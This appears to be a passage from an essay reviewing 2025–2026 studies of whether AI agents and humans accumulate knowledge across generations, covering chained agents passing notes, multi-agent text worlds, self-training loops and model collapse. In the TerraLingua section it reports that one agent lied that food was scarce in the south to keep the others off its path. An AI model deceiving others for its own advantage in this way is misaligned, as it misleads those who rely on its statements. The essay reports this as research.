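The two articles are partly about different AI systems. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself and seeing which side won, while Farrell and colleagues mainly discuss models that learn to predict text. But Brinkmann and colleagues noted in 2023 that developers were already combining the two kinds of learning. Farrell and colleagues also stress, correctly, that people rate a model's answers and supply its questions. An answer can still be new, just as a chemist can make a discovery while working on a problem that an employer chose.

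Some evidence now suggests that language models can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested them in 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and made-up names. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the agent has done everything else correctly. The agent is not told any of this in advance, or even what the goal is. It sees only the screen, which includes a row of five marks showing its progress.

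OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.21 marks in a single attempt, or "life", without information. When it played eight lives and remembered them all, it averaged 4.57 marks over the last four and reached the goal in 82 per cent of them. It can't have read the rules, so it must have inferred them from what happened. These puzzles are small and don't test whether an AI can choose worthwhile goals of its own. But they do require building and revising models, which Farrell and colleagues considered far off.

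James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, has since helped combine the two views. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) still call AI a cultural and social technology, but one with its own effects on how culture evolves. They describe the same model as both a mirror and an engine of culture. For example, a model that has learned how political partisans argue can forecast what they will say in the next crisis. If partisans start using such models to write their arguments, forecasting becomes harder because the models influence what they are supposed to predict.

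### A strategy that outlasted the machines

Go players could still consult programs after 2016, so their improvement doesn't show whether people would keep a machine's discovery without the machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,155 people. Players made ten moves through a network, and each move won or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, to reach moves worth 400 points each. A learning program found this strategy in less than five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, while people had time to practise on six.

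The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were machines. Later players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from and copied that player's moves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it afterwards. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and in nine of them it survived to the end. About 30 to 50 per cent of the learners in each generation could describe the strategy in writing, so these learners weren't just copying moves.

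The mixed populations' lead over the all-human ones shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the fourth. Five generations are too few to show whether it would have disappeared.

The researchers designed the task so that people would rarely find the best strategy but could easily recognise and copy it. Not every machine discovery is so easy to pick up. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an earlier experiment in which people imitated an AI's better solutions at first, but later learners didn't adopt them. Brinkmann and colleagues also mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions but haven't yet gained new intuitions from it about how proteins fold. If most machine discoveries turn out to be like AlphaFold's, people could benefit from a growing body of knowledge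 that only machines can extend.

### Agents that leave texts behind

AI agents might also learn from one another. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents invented new languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that couldn't construct such a language alone. Bumblebees and chimpanzees have also learned skills that they apparently couldn't invent, but human trainers had to supply those skills, whereas other agents invented these languages. Passing on a language once doesn't show that agents can improve it repeatedly.

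A trend over several generations can also be misleading. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not increase reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The increase may have occurred because more successful strategies were passed on, or because the model made strategies a little more generous each time it rewrote them, whether or not generosity helped agents succeed. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by adding a version in which success has no effect on who survives.

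*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, looked for accumulation in a world where agents could die. Twenty agents started on a 50-by-50 grid. They needed food, lived for at most 100 steps, and could share energy, steal it or use it to produce offspring. Each agent saw only its immediate surroundings, its last action and a short note it had written to itself. But agents could leave texts on the grid for others to read, edit, carry off or destroy, and these texts could outlast their authors. A run could last 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes.

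Many of the texts were greetings or lists of places with food. Others proposed sharing energy, and in one run later agents developed such proposals into a formal protocol and then a master plan. But one agent warned that food was scarce in the south to keep the others away from its path, according to its private reasoning.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each. The table gives averages for six of them.

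| Version | Difference from the standard version | Steps before the run ended | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No motivation | Instructions gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | Instructions encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents saw the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
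| Inert | Agents could write texts but not see them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents in the creative version wrote a lot but neglected to find food or have offspring, so their populations lasted little longer than one lifetime. Populations with abundant food also collapsed early, and their agents were more likely to attack others and defend territory. These agents also had a longer memory, which shortened runs even when food was scarce, so we can't attribute the early collapses to plentiful food alone.

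To find out whether the texts built on one another, the researchers had other language models judge how new each text was and which earlier ones it drew on. The standard version had the longest chains of texts building on earlier ones, with an average maximum of 175 links, compared with 102 in the abundant version. The researchers conclude that accumulation needs a balance of moderate scarcity, modest instructions and texts that agents can read.

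But the standard runs also lasted about four times as long. Dividing the average duration by the average maximum length of a line of descent gives roughly one new link every ten steps in the standard version and every four in the abundant one. The standard version may therefore have had longer lines of descent mainly because its populations survived longer. Its texts were somewhat more complex, but the longer runs could have affected that too.

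The agents in *TerraLingua* clearly changed texts and learned from them, as Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria require. On average, a text reached about 41 per cent of the agents in its author's community. The criteria also require improvement, and it is much less clear that anything improved. If we judge the populations by survival, as we might with a foraging animal, those that couldn't see any texts did best.

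The researchers suggest that agents without texts to read had less to process. That is plausible, and agents that could see texts did share more and coordinate better. But better coordination should eventually produce some measurable success, and a longer line of descent or more elaborate wording doesn't count. The growing complexity of humpback songs raises the same problem. A simple test would be to give new agents either early or late texts from the same run and compare how much food each group finds.

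It is also unclear whether the agents had to learn these ideas from one another, because their model was trained on human writing about protocols, shared records and declarations of independence. An agent that posts an energy-sharing plan may be adapting something people thought of long ago, and another agent might well have written a similar plan without seeing the first. In Tennie's terms, the plans may all lie within the agents' zone of latent solutions.

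### What gets lost between one agent and the next

Liu's worlds provide a better test because they have scores and known rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. Each world's designer had fitted all its rules into a note of that length, and agents that read the designer's note almost always succeeded. Starting positions changed between lives, so passing on a list of moves was no use.

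Scores improved along the chains. GPT-6 Astra's average rose from 2.21 marks without information to 4.12 in the second half of the chain, and scores across the six models generally kept rising until the eighth life. Agents made discoveries, their successors learned these from the notes and did better, and the process repeated. This meets all four core criteria, more clearly than anything in *TerraLingua* does.

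But the single agent did better. Depending on the model, it needed only two and a half to four lives to do about as well as the eighth agent in a chain. With homing pigeons, by contrast, chains improved more than birds that flew alone. Liu's chains are therefore evidence that AI agents can accumulate knowledge, but not that a chain can accumulate more than one agent could learn from the same amount of experience.

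People may be better at this. Liu cites a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of people played unfamiliar video games, with each player getting two lives and leaving a message for the next. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The comparison with Liu's agents isn't exact, because the agents had only one life each and faced a new starting position every time.

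The agents were good at keeping rules and bad at adding them. When one of the notes by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89 per cent of the time. When a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14 per cent of the time. Suppose notes state a share p of the rules correctly, and ignore mistaken rules. The share stops rising when losses equal gains:

0.11p = 0.14(1 − p), so p = 0.56

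The actual share levelled off at about 50 per cent from the fifth life. Any population that loses a fixed fraction of its knowledge and adds little reaches the same kind of limit. GPT-6.1 Sol's chains might have stopped improving soon after the eighth life if Liu had continued them.

Liu then varied what each agent received and what the writer of the note could see. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where its chains lost the most.

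| What the next agent received | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record and no note | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because the same agent played all eight lives | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm, since a newcomer that read the full record did as well as the original agent. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Writers recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 marks between the top and bottom rows, or 70 per cent, by reading the full record before writing a note of the same length.

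An agent can discover some rules only by comparing observations from several lives. In the world with the dials, a pattern of lamps from the second life might mean nothing until an agent compares it with a different pattern from the fifth. The agent that saw the first pattern had no reason to mention it in its notes, so by the fifth life no agent could make the comparison. Asking agents to record their evidence or list what they had ruled out made little difference. Longer notes helped because they had room for observations that no agent yet understood.

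A new agent can read everything its predecessor saw and did, which gives it an advantage over a child, who can't inherit a parent's complete memories. The records of eight short lives fit easily into what a model can read at once, but those of a million agents would not. Some agent would have to summarise them and guess which details might matter later. Copies of a model wouldn't depend on such summaries if they pooled changes to their weights, but Liu's agents couldn't do that.

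Liu is the only author of the study and hasn't released its code. The worlds are artificial, and Liu does not claim that agents would lose as much when they hand over real work. Agents also lost more in harder worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds that it could work out within two lives, and about one mark in worlds that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. The stronger models lost most in worlds that the weaker ones could hardly learn, so a better model may have the same trouble with harder problems.

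### When models train on one another's work

The agents in these experiments ended up with better notes or more elaborate texts, but their underlying models stayed the same. Accumulation can produce better AI only if one system's discoveries change how later systems work.

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a small version of such a loop for mathematics and science questions. Four language models, all tiny by current standards, repeated the following steps:

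1. Each model tried to solve a set of problems by itself.
2. The other models checked each solution, and it survived only if they all accepted it.
3. The models ranked the surviving solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best went into a shared store.
4. Once the store had gained 1,024 solutions, the models trained on them and started again on problems suited to their new ability.

The models' average scores on four standard tests rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. Their final scores were about 3 to 6 points higher than those from the best method in which a model learned from its own solutions. Because the training changed the models themselves, they could use what they had learned without looking anything up.

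Zhuang then removed parts of the loop one at a time. The four models had averaged 41.5 points at the start and reached 54.8 with the complete loop. They averaged 45.5 without training on the stored solutions and 37.8 without the checking. The last figure is below the starting average, apparently because sharing unchecked work spread mistakes faster than good ideas.

Other research points to the same danger. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes "model collapse", in which a model gets worse because much of its training data came from other models. Rare cases gradually disappear from the data, and each new model learns a simpler and more distorted picture of the world. So AI output can make later systems better or worse, depending largely on how well people separate good output from bad. This is easier in mathematics than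 in medicine or history, which is one reason Zhuang chose mathematics.

Zhuang's loop is also a long way from an intelligence explosion. A person designed the procedure, and the models never improved it. They narrowed the gap to much larger models on tests with known answers, so they were catching up with existing knowledge rather than extending it. Their improvement also levelled off. A loop could improve its models for several rounds but gain less each time, approaching a limit instead of speeding up.

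### Whether AI reduces the variety people build on

Henrich's model of toolmaking implies that AI could help individuals while slowing the growth of their collective knowledge. This would happen if AI reduced both α, the loss in copying, and β, the variation among learners that occasionally produces one who surpasses the master.

Zhong and colleagues use this model to compare using AI as a complement, where a person asks for suggestions but still writes the essay, with using it as a substitute, where the AI writes most of it. They assume both uses reduce learners' errors and the variety of their results, and that substitution reduces both more. In one comparison, complementary use cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while substitution cuts each by half.

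If 1,000 people all copy the same master at Henrich's difficult skill (α = 7, β = 1), the average learner ends up at −α + 0.577β ≈ −6.4 relative to the master, and the best learner at −α + β(0.577 + ln 1,000) ≈ +0.5.

| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner, relative to the master | Best learner, relative to the master |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | −6.42 | +0.48 |
| Complement | 5.6 | 0.95 | −5.05 | +1.51 |
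| Substitute | 3.5 | 0.5 | −3.21 | +0.24 |

People who use AI as a substitute do best on average at first, so others have good reason to imitate them. But the best learner becomes the next generation's master, and the best learner using AI as a complement gains a further 1.27 units over the best using it as a substitute every generation. The average complement user would overtake the average substitute user in the third generation. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, where people adopted AI gradually, this took 18 generations.

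In a single mixed population, substitution took over because it always gave better results in the short run. Complements could win only if people mostly copied the habits of their own group, so that groups with more variety had time to outperform the others. In one simulation, having 85 per cent of contacts within the group was enough, but a wider set of runs required more than about 90 per cent. Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping boundaries between organisations and developing more varied models.

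These results follow from assumptions that nobody has tested over many generations. The researchers concede that Henrich's model lacks strong quantitative support. They also concede that people working with AI might go through generations of ideas so fast that they get very far before any slowdown. If substitutes reduced α by half but β by only 5 per cent, they would be better than complements in both the short and the long run. The prediction therefore depends on how much AI narrows what people produce.

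The evidence so far suggests that AI makes work somewhat less varied. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, who found that generative AI made individuals' work more creative but reduced the variety of the work as a whole. They also cite evidence that texts from language models are more alike than texts by people, even when users turn up the randomness, partly because these comparisons set many different people against a few models. These studies measure single pieces of work at one time, so they can't show whether people who rely on AI for years make fewer discoveries.

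Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be less accurate about rare or new situations than about those common in their training data, which could make culture more uniform. They also see an economic problem, because the companies that distribute information profit from getting it cheaply, while the people who produce it need to be paid. If AI companies kept most of the proceeds, fewer people might be able to afford the slow work of producing something unusual, and later models would have less new material to learn from.

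But machines can also add variety. In the network experiment, nearly all the people who had no contact with machines missed the best strategy because they shared a dislike of early losses. The machines, without this bias, introduced the strategy to the mixed populations, which would probably never have found it otherwise. The effect seems to depend on whether a machine searches for itself or steers everyone towards what people already tend to say.

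Zhuang's mixed group of models improved faster and reached a higher level than more uniform groups. The weaker models gained the most, without lowering the stronger models' performance. This supports Levy's claim that machines would benefit from partners who think differently, although all the partners in Zhuang's experiment were other machines.
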